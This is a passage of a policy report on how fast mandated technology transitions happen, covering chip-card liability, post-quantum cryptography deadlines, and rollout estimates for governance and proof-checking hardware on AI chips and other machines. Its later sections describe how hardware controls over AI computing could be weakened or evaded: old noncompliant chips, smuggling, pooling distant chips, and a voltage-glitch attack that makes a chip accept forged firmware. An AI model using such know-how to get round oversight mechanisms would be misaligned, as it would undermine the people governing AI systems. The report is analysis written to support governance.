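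Software would probably slow the adoption of proof-checking hardware. A GPU that runs only proof-carrying code is little use until programmers supply proofs with their programs, and they have little reason to do so until such GPUs are common.

### When an upgrade pays for itself

An owner who considers only money should upgrade when

L × T > C,

where *L* is the expected yearly loss that the upgrade would prevent, *T* is the number of years it would cover and *C* is its cost. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, cite an estimate of $500 to $1,000 for a chip terminal. The chargeback study by Hayashi and colleagues gives shops' fraud losses as a share of sales, by type of shop. The table applies those rates to an imaginary terminal that takes $200,000 a year in swiped payments for five years. The last column is the actual share of in-person sales that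 used a chip in the year after the shift.

| Type of shop | Five-year loss at the rate before the shift | Five-year loss at the rate after it | Sales using a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $140 | $2,540 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $50 | $1,260 | 46% |
| Airlines, hotels and car rental | $325 | $900 | 18% |
| Restaurants and bars | $100 | $300 | 13% |

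At the earlier rates, none of these businesses would have recovered the cost of even a $500 terminal. After the shift, department stores and grocers would have recovered the cost of a $1,000 terminal, but a restaurant would not have recovered $500 unless each terminal took in about $334,000 a year. Restaurants that waited therefore probably made a sensible choice, at least for themselves. The benefit also depends on how long the business will keep operating, since a grocer planning to retire in two years would avoid losses of only about $500.

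Grocers used chips more than department stores did despite lower fraud losses, so the calculation leaves something out. Grocers may take more money at each till. The loss rates also include fraud on swiped cards that had no chip, which the bank still covered. The losses of a shop that kept its old reader would therefore have grown as banks issued more chip cards.

The same calculation shows why subsidies can be expensive. A payment of just over $200 would make a $500 terminal worthwhile for the restaurant in the table. Suppose an authority can't tell which shops need the payment, so it offers it to 100 shops, 70 of which would have upgraded anyway. It spends about $20,000 to get 30 extra upgrades, or roughly $670 each, which is more than the terminal costs.

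### Measuring the effect of one tool

Authorities usually combined several of these tools. The United States ended analogue television with a tuner requirement, coupons and a hard cutoff, and California used grants, fines and registration blocks with truck owners. Authorities also choose tools to suit the circumstances. A hard cutoff, for example, is an option only where somebody controls a network or service that the old devices need. A ranking of the tools by how quickly past transitions finished would therefore reflect those circumstances as much as the tools themselves.

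The chargeback study compares the years beginning in October 2013 and October 2015. Its data come from payment processors that handled just over 20 percent of American signature payments in the first year and about 30 percent in the second, and the two groups of processors only partly overlap. Fuel stations again provide a rough comparison group, since the shift did not yet apply to their pumps. Only 1 percent of their in-person sales used a chip, far less than at any type of shop in the table, though pumps also cost more to convert.

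Fuel stations' fraud losses nevertheless rose fourfold, from 1.3 to 5.3 basis points of sales. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that thieves worked harder to exploit the magnetic stripe while they still could. That might explain most of the roughly threefold rise in restaurants' losses on swiped payments, but surely not the eighteenfold rise at department stores. The comparison is imperfect because the later deadline covered only pumps, and some of the stations' losses may have come from sales inside their shops.

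In slides that accompanied their paper, Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan compare cash machine fraud in the United States and Britain in the 1990s. American banks had to pay for the fraud, while British banks could often make the customer pay. Britain had more fraud, which the researchers attribute to British banks having less reason to invest in prevention. The slides give no figures, and the two countries' banks differed in other ways, but the result supports putting liability on whoever is best able to prevent the loss.

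The television coupons provide a rough test of a subsidy. The last unready households did not prepare any faster after the coupon waiting list was cleared, so a shortage of coupons was probably not their main obstacle.

One American card issuer came closer to running an experiment, though it tested a safeguard rather than an enforcement tool. According to Cooper and Zywicki, it gave a sample of its customers credit cards that required a PIN, and the number or value of their transactions fell by 8 percent. The issuer then planned to return to signatures. Customers presumably switched to cards that were easier to use, and owners of proof-checking hardware might likewise switch to machines without it if they could still get them.

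Results can also depend on when the measurement stops. After Britain introduced PINs, fraud with lost and stolen cards fell from £68.5 million in 2006 to £44.4 million in 2010. By 2015 it had risen to £74.1 million, as thieves found ways to steal the PIN along with the card.

### Letting owners judge their own risk

The law professors Cooper and Zywicki argue that the liability shift was better than a mandate. The card networks could have required a chip reader in every shop that accepted their cards. But shops differ greatly in how much fraud they attract, and a uniform rule would make low-risk shops spend more on security than they saved, a cost they would pass on to customers. A corner sandwich shop, for example, attracts little counterfeit card fraud because it has little worth stealing, and its owner probably knows this better than Visa does. Under a liability shift, that owner can keep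 the old reader and accept the risk. This lets owners use what they know about their own shops to decide whether to upgrade, without anyone having to collect that information.

The low use of chips in restaurants fits this argument. In a July 2015 Wells Fargo survey of small businesses, 29 percent of merchants planned to upgrade and 21 percent said they never would. Among those who did not intend to upgrade by October, 41 percent said the liability shift did not worry them. Some had presumably judged their risk correctly, but others may hardly have thought about it.

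A shop owner also knows mostly about past fraud, but future fraud depends on what other shops do. As they upgrade, thieves move to shops that haven't. An old reader can also harm people outside the shop, because thieves can copy a card there and use the copy elsewhere. Cooper and Zywicki say that Visa's rules make the shop liable for such losses, but someone first has to trace the stolen data to that shop.

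The rule also left shops that had upgraded with little financial reason to refuse a card with a damaged chip, even though the cashier may be the only person who can see the damage. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, notes that banks generally pay for counterfeit fraud when a chip reader falls back to the magnetic stripe.

Cooper and Zywicki consider a similar problem on the banks' side: banks might put less effort into detecting fraud if shops pay for it. Cooper and Zywicki expect this effect to be small because customers use each card in many shops, most of which will have upgraded. Their broader case also assumes that card networks choose the rule that is best for the whole system. The retailers who sued the networks would probably disagree, and in the payoff table above, both sides can upgrade even when the upgrades cost more than the fraud.

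These arguments concern how well a liability shift handles card fraud, where some holdouts are acceptable. Cooper and Zywicki say that a payment system should not aim for zero fraud. A bank can refund a customer, and a shop can usually afford the chargeback. A liability shift fails when a single holdout could cause more harm than it could pay for.

Suppose an old DNA synthesiser has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But a laboratory with assets of $5 million can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $5 a year. Fitting a safety component would save it $50 in expected liability over ten years, so it would refuse to pay even $100 for one, although the expected harm over that time is $100 million. These numbers are invented, but expected liability falls far short of expected harm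 whenever the possible harm is far larger than the owner's assets.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, and insurers might require the component before offering cover. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic either, so premiums would still reflect only a small part of the risk. An authority would need a tool that works before harm occurs, such as a ban on use or a hard cutoff. It could enforce a ban only on machines it could find, and a cutoff would stop only machines that depended on something the authority controlled.

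## Plans for post-quantum cryptography

Governments are already trying to replace the encryption behind most payments, software updates and private messages before anyone builds a quantum computer large enough to break it. Such a computer would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one. The United States, Britain and the European Union want their most sensitive systems on new encryption by about 2030, and nearly everything else by 2035.

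### What a quantum computer would break

The threatened methods are forms of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key, which stays secret. Two strangers can use these keys to agree on a secret over an open line, a step called key establishment, and then use that secret to encrypt their conversation. The owner of a private key can also sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A phone checks the signature on an update before installing it, and a browser checks the signature on a website's certificate, in which a trusted company vouches for the site's key.

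The two main families of public-key cryptography are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would solve both problems quickly on a quantum computer. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

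An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *s* years, the migration takes *m* years and a quantum computer arrives in *q* years, some secrets will leak if

s + m > q.

GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) cites experts who expect a quantum computer that can break today's public-key cryptography in 10 to 20 years. If an agency took four years to switch, messages it sent just before finishing would stay secret for only 6 to 16 years. Medical records often need to stay secret for longer, and a later upgrade can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Attackers can't forge signatures until the computer exists, which is presumably why the American timetable puts key establishment first.

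The old methods are also built into many things. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists software libraries, security hardware, certificates and communications protocols, all of which must support the new methods. Some chips check every update against a public key that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware. If that key belongs to an old method, the owner can't safely use an update to replace it, because a forger could sign an update too. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The migration also affects physical security equipment, including door locks. *GSA begins quantum security efforts for digital and physical systems* (Kelley, 2026)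 reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, is expanding its tests of physical security equipment to support the migration.

### The timetables

NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a selection process of about ten years: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A presidential memorandum of May 2022 had already set 2035 as the target for the whole federal government. On 22 June 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), which set earlier dates for "high value assets" and for systems where a breach would do the most damage. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), memorandum M-26-15, gave agencies detailed instructions.

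| Date | What is due in the United States |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Agencies' migration plans |
| 19 December 2026 | A proposed rule for federal contractors |
| End of 2027 | A trial migration of some of NIST's own systems |
| 2 January 2030 | Support for TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections |
| End of 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment in priority systems; compliance by contractors |
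| End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures in priority systems |
| 2035 | Remaining federal systems |

NIST finalized its own retirement dates in October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the old public-key methods become "deprecated" after 2030, meaning that users accept a known risk, and "disallowed" after 2035. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but the final version covers every approved size of RSA and elliptic-curve key (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

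In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to change, finish their most important upgrades by 2031 and complete the migration by 2035. The European Union's member states agreed in June 2025 that each should start by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and move as many others as feasible by 2035. The American, British and European plans all share the 2035 date, but this is weak evidence that the work will take that long, because European officials had seen the American target when they chose theirs.

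These documents record what governments intend and which obstacles they already know about, as Britain's 2011 plan to finish installing smart meters by 2019 did, so they can't establish how long the migration will take. The wording also leaves room for delay. Vought asked agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, and the 2035 phase depends on which products are on sale by then. The order is subject to available funds and sets no penalty for late agencies, which was also a weakness of the federal IPv6 mandates.

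Unlike in most of the earlier mandates, the first big revision moved dates earlier. Contractors may have the tightest schedule. The order directs officials to propose a rule requiring contractors to meet all applicable NIST standards by the end of 2030. If the final rule includes signatures, contractors will have a year less than the agencies they work for.

### Browsers and everything else

Web browsers have adopted post-quantum key establishment quickly. Google Chrome began using it by default on desktop computers in April 2024. Cloudflare found it in about 2 percent of secure connections early that year, and in more than half of the traffic from human visitors by late October 2025.

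Adoption has been fast partly because the new method works alongside the old one. When a browser opens a connection, it sends the website two public keys, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum. If the website supports both methods, it uses both, and the two sides combine the resulting secrets into a single key. If it supports only the older method, it uses that alone, and the visitor notices no difference. A handful of companies write nearly all browsers and update them automatically, and a few more, such as Cloudflare, handle a large share of the world's websites. Most site owners therefore didn't have to do anything, like the customers of providers that turned on IPv6 by default.

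Cloudflare's figure is a share of traffic through its own network. It leaves out most links inside companies and between machines, and it doesn't measure the use of post-quantum signatures. Signatures are harder to change, partly because the post-quantum ones are so large. The smallest ML-DSA signature in the standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Vought's estimate of 1 to 2 kilobytes for ML-DSA is too low. A secure web connection typically carries five signatures and two public keys. These take about 450 bytes with elliptic curves and would take nearly 15,000 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. At the end of 2025, browsers did not yet trust any post-quantum certificates from the companies that vouch for public websites.

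Federal agencies had not got far either. GAO checked whether 24 of them had taken three preparatory steps: listing their vulnerable cryptography, working out the funding they needed and planning tests. None had fully done so. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and only 12 agreed with them outright. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025 and spent a year preparing the public version. Some agencies have probably improved since the executive order. Still, their migration plans were due 16 days after the public report came out, and an agency with an incomplete inventory could not have known how much cryptography it had to replace.

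The same gap makes the cost estimates less reliable. In 2024 the White House estimated that the transition would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That is close to the $8.4 billion the government spent on the year 2000 problem. But the White House estimate predates the 2030 deadlines, and GAO found that agencies lacked processes for identifying the money they would need, so the actual cost could be very different.

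Testing is another known obstacle. Federal agencies are supposed to buy cryptographic products only after NIST's validation programme has approved them, and the programme has a queue. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the queue would be in much better shape if the agency hadn't recently lost staff. The executive order gives NIST 180 days to speed up validation but provides no new money for staff. A similar wait for certification held up American shops that had new chip readers.

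Embedded devices will probably take longest. A small sensor may lack the memory for larger keys, its maker may have gone out of business, and someone may have to visit it to update it. If such devices lasted exactly 15 years, owners replaced them only when they failed, and every new one supported post-quantum methods from the start of 2027, 40 percent of those in use at the end of 2035 would still date from before 2027. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few sellers are required to support post-quantum methods by then. The NSA's requirement for new purchases takes effect on 1 January 2027 but applies only to national security systems, the classified and military networks that the executive order's main deadlines leave out. Vought told civilian agencies to give priority to replacing systems that can't be upgraded. That is sensible, but agencies have often avoided replacing these systems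 because of the cost.

### How long earlier retirements took

The internet has retired weak cryptography before, including SHA-1, Triple DES and TLS 1.0. SHA-1 turns any file into a short fingerprint. A digital signature is applied to that fingerprint, so a forger who can make two files with the same fingerprint can swap one for the other. Triple DES is an old cipher for encrypting data, and TLS 1.0 is an early version of the protocol for secure web connections. The table uses the dates of each technology's standard, the best-known published attacks on it, and the decisions by NIST or browser makers to stop accepting it.

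| Technology | Replacement standard | Published attack | Withdrawal | Years from attack | Years from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 in web certificates | 2002 | 2005 | 2017, by the main browsers | 12 | 15 |
| Triple DES | 2001 | 2016 | End of 2023, by NIST | 7 | 22 |
| TLS 1.0 | 2008 | 2011 | 2020, by the main browsers | 9 | 12 |

Post-quantum standards were published in 2024, so finishing by 2035 would take 11 years, less than any of the three earlier transitions took after its replacement appeared. Those transitions were also smaller, because each replaced one component, while this one replaces nearly every use of public-key cryptography. But there was little urgency to leave Triple DES before 2016, whereas governments are already pressing for this change.

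NIST's 2024 draft described 10 to 20 years as the historical time from standardising a cryptographic algorithm to fully integrating it. Pogorelec, citing NIST, also reports the range as the length of past transitions, but EconoTimes gives it as a forecast for the post-quantum migration. If the 2024 standards took as long, the migration would finish between 2034 and 2044, so 2035 is close to the best case.

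The withdrawal dates in the table also make the transitions look faster than they were, because they mark when browsers or NIST stopped accepting the old technology, not when the last user gave it up. NIST plans to remove SHA-1 from its remaining uses only by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack. Browsers can update themselves within weeks, but somebody has to replace a card terminal, and payment companies took longer to switch in both web retirements. Certificate companies were supposed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, but that February Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed to an exception for Worldpay, a payment processor with more than 10,000 card terminals that could not accept newer certificates. The card industry also postponed its own deadline for leaving early versions of TLS from June 2016 to June 2018.

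### When the replacement may need replacing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published results its AI had found about lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who knows only the public key has an awkward description of the grid and a point slightly off it, and has to find the nearest grid point. The private key makes this easy. The NIST standards use grids with a repeating algebraic structure, which allows much smaller keys but also gives an attacker something extra to exploit.

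The new attack exploits that structure and needs a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as

n^(O(log n)),

where *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. To see what such a formula means, compare n^(log₂ n) with the exponential 2ⁿ. When *n* rises from 256 to 1,024, the first grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ and the second from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Making the blocks bigger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

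These small numbers understate the computation needed to break anything in use, because the real formula contains large terms that the comparison leaves out. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new algorithms would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still infeasible. The two standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so the formula doesn't directly describe how their security grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

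CIRG nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. SHA-1 is a mildly reassuring precedent, because researchers took 12 years to get from the theoretical attack of 2005 to two real files with the same fingerprint. But they didn't have today's AI. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), in July 2026 Anthropic's AI took a few hours on one server to recover working keys for a small test version of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering but that no deployed system used.

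AI may also threaten the older methods. On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. The next day NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. It also called for an urgent review of cryptographers' projections, given how capable AI tools had become.

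An owner could reasonably ask why they should hurry to install something they may have to replace again. CIRG answers that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so waiting means keeping the weaker option. This argument is convincing for software that is easy to change, but less so for a device that has to last 20 years and can be changed only once. Even on such a device, the old method is worse for any secret that an attacker might be recording now.

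Browsers use hybrids that combine an elliptic-curve method with a lattice method, so an attacker has to break both. This protects users if somebody finds a way to break lattices with an ordinary computer, but does little against a quantum computer that can break lattices, because the same machine would break the elliptic-curve part as well. For that case, CIRG recommends hybrids of methods based on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardise more of them, even less efficient ones. For signatures, SLH-DSA is already available as an alternative that doesn't use lattices, though its signatures can run to tens of kilobytes. The equivalent for key establishment, HQC, is still unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes.

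The more general remedy is cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping systems secure and running. Vought told agencies to put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. But an attacker can trick a system that accepts several algorithms into using the weakest. Vought's solution is to make sure that administrators can set devices to refuse the old algorithms, but they can do this only once everything the device connects to has been upgraded.

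Agility is also hardest to provide in the devices that most need it. Building a signature method permanently into a chip makes the chip harder to tamper with, but also impossible to repair if the method fails. Designers of proof-checking hardware would face the same choice, because the hardware would presumably use signatures to tell genuine updates to its safety rules from forged ones. If the method were permanent and somebody later broke it, every unit would have to be replaced.

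## Rollout estimates for proof-checking hardware

No government requires proof-checking hardware and no company sells it at scale, so nobody can measure how fast it spreads. The closest published estimates are for governance features on AI chips, which would report or limit what a chip does without requiring a proof. Most are roughly three to eight years. That would be faster than many past mandates, but most of the estimates cover only the time until the old chips stop mattering to the biggest AI companies, when many of those chips would still work.

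### What exists at the end of 2026

The design closest to proof-checking hardware is the guarantee processor, a rule-enforcing component that would sit beside an AI chip. Its designers want it to run general-purpose programs, so it could presumably run a proof checker. A rollout estimate for the guarantee processor is therefore a fair guide for proof-checking hardware, though it leaves out the work of writing the safety rules.

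*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum overview of the field, says that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but that by about the start of 2026 no project to build the design was active. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that nobody has fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks. Both accounts could be right if the prototype measured power use from outside the chip, like one mentioned in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). At least two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, are working on physical protection for AI hardware.

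Legislators have mostly been interested in where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, includes location checks, but it was still at an early stage when the forum overview appeared. Nvidia already seems to offer such checks as an option. The chip answers coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A location check costs much less than a guarantee processor, partly because it doesn't involve checking what the chip is computing.

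### The estimates and what they rest on

The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. As Ansari quotes them, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding the component to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years from when the manufacturer begins serious work. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne cite sources that put a major redesign at about 3 years. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, for the older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI.

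Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would take 2 to 5 years to design and implement a guarantee processor, whether engineers retrofit it or add it to new chips. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they report low confidence in most of their estimates.

| Estimate | Hardware | Total years | What counts as finished |
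|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers | Built into new chips | 5.5–8 | "Sufficiently widespread" use |
| Petrie and Aarne | Built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 | Old chips no longer useful for the most advanced AI |
| Scher and Thiergart | New or retrofitted | 2–5 | Designed and implemented |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof, built into new chips | 6–12 | In place at major data centres |
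| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-evident, retrofitted | 3–8 | In place at major data centres |

The rough agreement between these ranges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Aarne co-wrote two of the estimates, and the forum overview takes the 2024 report's estimate and subtracts a year for progress since then. None of the estimates is based on a past rollout of similar hardware.

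According to the forum overview, the 2024 report allows 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof chips, which differs from Ansari's account of the report. The report covers several levels of security, so the two are probably quoting estimates for different levels. The longer range seems more relevant to proof-checking hardware, because the owner has physical access to the machine and may want to cheat. Adding 4 years for the chips to spread gives a total of 8 to 12 years.

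Other evidence suggests that 18 months of development is optimistic. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, that would produce only a mature prototype for industry to take over. It argues that companies are unlikely to build the technology by themselves in time for the data centres now under construction.

Ansari worries that governments have limited time to impose the requirement. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a rule that binds them covers almost every new one. Ansari sketches a pessimistic scenario in which this leverage has eroded by about 2032 and an optimistic one in which it lasts until about 2036. If chip companies began work at the start of 2027, the 5.5 to 8 years would end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That supports Ansari's view that there is "essentially no margin for delay",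 although the 2032 and 2036 dates come from scenarios and could easily be wrong by several years.

### How fast old chips lose their share

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total in use will double about as fast. Suppose that every new chip complies from a certain date and that no old chip retires. After *t* years, the old chips' share of all computing power is

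2^(−t/0.75),

which is about 6 percent after three years and 2.5 percent after four.

Older chips' share of the total number of chips falls more slowly than their share of computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. If the computing power of a new chip doubles every two years, the older ones will still make up about 18 percent of all chips after three years. Together they would still have as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had when the mandate began.

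The formula gives 6 percent whenever the mandate starts, so it doesn't show the effect of starting late. At the current pace, the computing power of noncompliant chips grows 2.5-fold with each year of delay. When the first compliant chips go on sale, the world will have four times as much noncompliant computing power as today if development takes 18 months, and forty times as much if it takes four years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises concern about this growth and describes retrofits as especially valuable because of it.

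*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governing new chips is enough. The 6 percent figure supports this view as long as each generation of advanced models needs far more computing power than the last, because someone with a fraction of the old chips could not keep up.

But people also keep getting more out of the same chips. According to Stanford's AI Index, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year, which explains only a factor of two. Much of the rest presumably came from smaller models and better software, which help old chips too. Old chips can therefore become more dangerous while their share of computing power shrinks.

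Adapting an existing model takes even less computing power. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which retrains a finished model for a new purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of what the original training used. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds, so people who own old chips in different places could pool them. A rule for new chips might limit the largest training runs for some years, but it would do little to stop people from running or adapting existing models.

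### How long the chips last

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the leading AI developers no longer want a generation of chips after 2.7 to 3.9 years, which can be long before the chips fail. Their owners can use them for smaller jobs or sell them. Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may still use hardware installed between 2025 and 2030. If a chip works for eight years, including time with a second owner, the last chips sold before a mandate will keep running for five years after the old chips' share has fallen to 6 percent.

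Some chips will also disappear from official records. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart use a site with that many chips as an example of a modest one that could join others in a prohibited training run.

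### Reaching the chips already in use

The surest way to deal with old chips is to replace them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips in 2024. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the stock grows to 40 million before a mandate begins, replacing it at the same price would cost $1.2 trillion.

Retrofitting would be cheaper. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that links a chip to the others, and sealing the server in an enclosure that shows if someone has tampered with it. They think a team could have such an enclosure ready in 1 to 3 years. The card could block a large training run, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. It would be less useful against someone running a small model on one machine, which doesn't need the network.

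The enclosure has to let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and it must hardly ever raise a false alarm. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have nearly three a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, as some designs propose in order to stop determined attackers, the owner would lose about 1,000 chips a year.

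Changing a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, requires no new parts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take 1 to 3 years to change the firmware of existing chips so that they stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence. They consider this approach very unlikely to be secure against a government. In one known attack, the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks whether its firmware is genuine, which makes it accept forged firmware.

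Retrofits may not work for every chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that inspectors could attach some monitoring devices to existing chips, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. They also warn that many of these technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

### DNA synthesisers and industrial controllers

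Nobody seems to have published a rollout estimate for the slower-changing machines that the proposal would also have to cover, such as DNA synthesisers and industrial controllers. Industrial controllers are the small computers that open valves and run motors in factories and power stations.

The estimates below assume that companies need 2 to 5 years to develop and certify the component, as Scher and Thiergart expect for AI chips, and that owners replace a machine only when it wears out. They also assume that coverage reaches 95 percent after about 1.1 times the machine's average service life, in line with forecasts for safety features in American cars. The service lives are guesses and include use by later owners.

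| Machine | Assumed average life | From the first compliant sales to 95% | From the decision to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser | 8–15 years | 9–17 years | 11–22 years |
| Industrial controller | 15–30 years | 17–33 years | 19–38 years |

If the growth of AI chips continues, chips with the component would provide 95 percent of AI computing power 5 to 8 years after the decision. The figures for the other machines are probably optimistic, because their makers have less reason than carmakers had to fit the component before the law requires it. Even at 95 percent, a world with 20,000 synthesisers would have 1,000 without the component.

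A government could try to speed up the replacement of synthesisers by controlling the chemicals they consume. If suppliers sold these only to owners of compliant machines, old synthesisers would stop working once their owners ran out. This would work somewhat like a hard cutoff, though owners could stockpile the chemicals or buy them abroad. Industrial controllers have no such supply to restrict. Replacing one may also mean stopping production and testing the new unit with the equipment it controls, so owners would probably wait for a planned shutdown.

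Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* suggests a way to change fewer machines. AI causes most of its harm by acting on the world, so a checker could sit between an untrusted AI and whatever it acts on. Millions of GPUs that run AI could then stay as they are. But it would be even more important to cover every synthesiser, because the checking would happen there.

### What AI could speed up

Goldhaber and Omohundro expect AI to make the transition much faster. In 2024 they reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, which it now can. In their optimistic scenario, chipmakers use such AI to quickly design provably secure chips for every function, and GPUs change to run only constrained models. They also think a disaster, such as an AI-powered attack on the power grid, would create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and they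 want detailed plans to be ready by then.

AI would help with some steps much more than others.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Nearly all the work of finding them | Checking that the mathematics describes the real machine |
| Chip design | Most of the engineering | Making and measuring test chips |
| Safety rules | Drafting and finding contradictions | Agreeing on what to forbid |
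| Fabrication | Planning and fault-finding | Production, and building any new factories |
| Certification | Reading documents and checking proofs | Physical tests and attempts to break in |
| Installation | Scheduling and instructions | Visits, shutdowns and waiting for replacements |
| Consent | Perhaps some of the negotiation | Passing laws and persuading owners and other countries |

Suppose a rollout takes eight years, with two for design and proofs, two for fabrication and testing, and four for the new chips to spread. If AI makes design and proofs ten times faster, the total falls to 6.2 years, and even if it makes them instant, the total is still six. The same saving would hardly matter in a 30-year rollout of industrial controllers.

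Writing the safety rules could be harder than producing the proofs. A sceptic commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post challenged readers to write a rule for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking a well-known scientist's research. AI could suggest many such rules and find loopholes in them, but biologists and governments would still have to decide which research to allow.

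A disaster would mainly speed up the decision to require the hardware. After the Chatsworth train crash, the United States took less than five weeks to require automatic braking, but twelve years to get it working on every required mile of track. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2 to 5 years already assumes the kind of political will that a disaster creates, so we shouldn't shorten it for that reason. A frightened government might also ban old machines and pay their owners, instead of only regulating new ones. Officials would then not have to wait for the old machines to wear out, but they would still have to find them.

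AI could also make the transition longer. Omohundro notes that the advances that help defenders write secure software also help attackers find flaws. Scher and Thiergart think it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. A component might therefore need replacing before it had reached every machine. The new results on lattices have similarly raised doubts about encryption that organisations are still installing.

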